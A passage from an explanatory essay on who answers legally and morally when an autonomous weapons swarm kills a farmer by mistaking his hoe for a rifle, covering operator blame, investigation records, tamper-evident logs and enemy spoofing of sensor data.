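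The developer matters more in this version because no one checks the software's labels. A company that hid the error rate from the army may have given the commander a good defence and exposed itself to claims under national law. An engineer who travels with the unit and adjusts the target settings during the fighting is closer to being a participant in the attack, but a prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge and, at the ICC, purpose as well.

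The case against the state is strongest here because the state approved a weapon and a way of using it that left nobody able to correct a foreseeable error. The advance control directive that Devitt proposes would at least help an investigator by recording who accepted the risk to the farmers and on what evidence.

### When the operator takes the blame

Concern about the responsibility gap can lead an army to commit the opposite injustice and blame the nearest person for a failure she couldn't prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system may instead take the blame and so protect the system.

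An operator is easy to blame because her name is next to the approval. The officer who set how long she had to decide and the engineer who chose how large a picture she saw made their decisions months earlier, and the log may not mention them. Punishing one operator also costs less than withdrawing every robot with the same fault, but it leaves the fault in place for the next operator.

According to Devitt, people aren't morally responsible for a decision if someone coerced them, if they couldn't have foreseen the result, or if circumstances made them incapable of deciding. For the operator, this means asking whether the screen gave her a chance to notice the hoe, whether she had time to act, whether she was free to refuse, and whether her order could have reached the gun. If any answer is no, investigators should turn to whoever created that situation.

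Investigators can check an operator's decision by showing the same pictures for the same number of seconds to other trained operators who don't know the outcome. If eight out of ten also approve the shot, replacing the original operator will solve very little, but if only one does, her conduct should be examined more closely.

Bo and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon may also help its user conceal intent or knowledge. They note that automation bias and confusing screens can keep users from noticing risks, which makes negligence hard to prove. An operator who says the software identified a man as armed may be giving an honest explanation or an excuse, and an investigator can't tell which without knowing what else the operator saw.

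### The record an investigation needs

States must investigate suspected war crimes, but no international rules prescribe how. An army may begin with a routine assessment after the strike, a safety investigation into a technical fault or an administrative inquiry into the facts, any of which can lead to a criminal case. Critics say that military investigators trust military sources over civilian ones and too often find a regrettable accident where there was a wider failure. Outside investigators usually see only what the state agrees to share.

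The quality of the record therefore matters a great deal. For the farmer's death, an investigator would need at least the following.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Each approval, with the person's name, the target, the limits and the time | Whether anyone approved an attack on this man or only on a class of people |
| A copy of the operator's screen, including other open alerts | Whether she could have noticed the hoe, and what else needed her attention |
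| The source and age of every picture, position and label | Whether the gun detected the farmer itself or relied on the scout |
| Messages between the robots, each marked with the original reading behind it | Whether two reports came from one picture |
| The software version and settings on each robot, and who last changed them | Which engineers and officers to question |
| The link status of each robot, with orders sent and received | Whether an order to stop could have arrived in time |
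| The commander's orders and the test results available beforehand | What the commander knew or should have known |

All the robots need to keep the same time. If two clocks differ by three seconds, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the operator's order to stop came before or after the shot.

Oktenli also wants the record to show the probability the software assigned to each label, when the sensors disagreed, and whether the label changed before it settled. If the scout switched between "armed person" and "person with tool" six times in ten seconds, the single label on the operator's screen was misleading, and the designers who hid that uncertainty would have to explain why they did so.

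Even with a log, investigators may not be able to tell why the software assigned a label, because with machine learning they can often see the inputs and outputs but not how one led to the other. They can, however, rerun the same version on the stored pictures and test whether it mistakes other hoes for rifles. They cannot do this if the army kept only the labels or has since overwritten the software.

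Robots can give investigators a second-by-second record of what their sensors detected, which a soldier with a rifle usually can't. Britain has argued that this automatic recording might improve accountability. But a vehicle packed with explosives destroys its log when it detonates, so it has to send the record to another robot or to the operator first. If jamming prevents that, the most important minutes may be missing from the record.

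### Why a tamper-proof log can still be wrong

Engineers can make a log very hard to alter without detection. In one common method, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes "person with tool" to "armed person", the codes no longer match. Storing copies on several robots makes it harder to replace the whole log. These measures protect the record from an officer who wants to cover up a mistake, but they can't reveal an error in the original entry, such as the scout recording a hoe as a rifle.

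False data can also come from the enemy. Oktenli describes an adversary who distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over weeks, while the swarm's internal records remain consistent. Suppose the enemy interferes with satellite positioning and shifts the robots' recorded positions by two metres a day. After three weeks, the shared map is 42 metres out. The robots' data still match and no entry looks unusual, but a gun that aims by the map may fire at a farmhouse instead of the bunker beside it.

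Oktenli therefore treats protecting the integrity of the inputs as a separate obligation from keeping consistent records. An army can compare the robots' positions with a surveyed landmark each morning, test the cameras against known objects and keep the raw pictures as well as the labels. These checks also help decide who answers for the attack. If the enemy's interference was undetectable, the operator and commander may not be at fault. If a five-minute check would have revealed it but the commander cancelled the check to save time, the commander bears much more responsibility.

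Investigators also need evidence from outside the robot group, such as marks on the ground, pictures from an unconnected drone and accounts from people who were there. If every robot recorded a farmer's hoe as a rifle, the farmer's neighbours may be the only witnesses who can correct the error.
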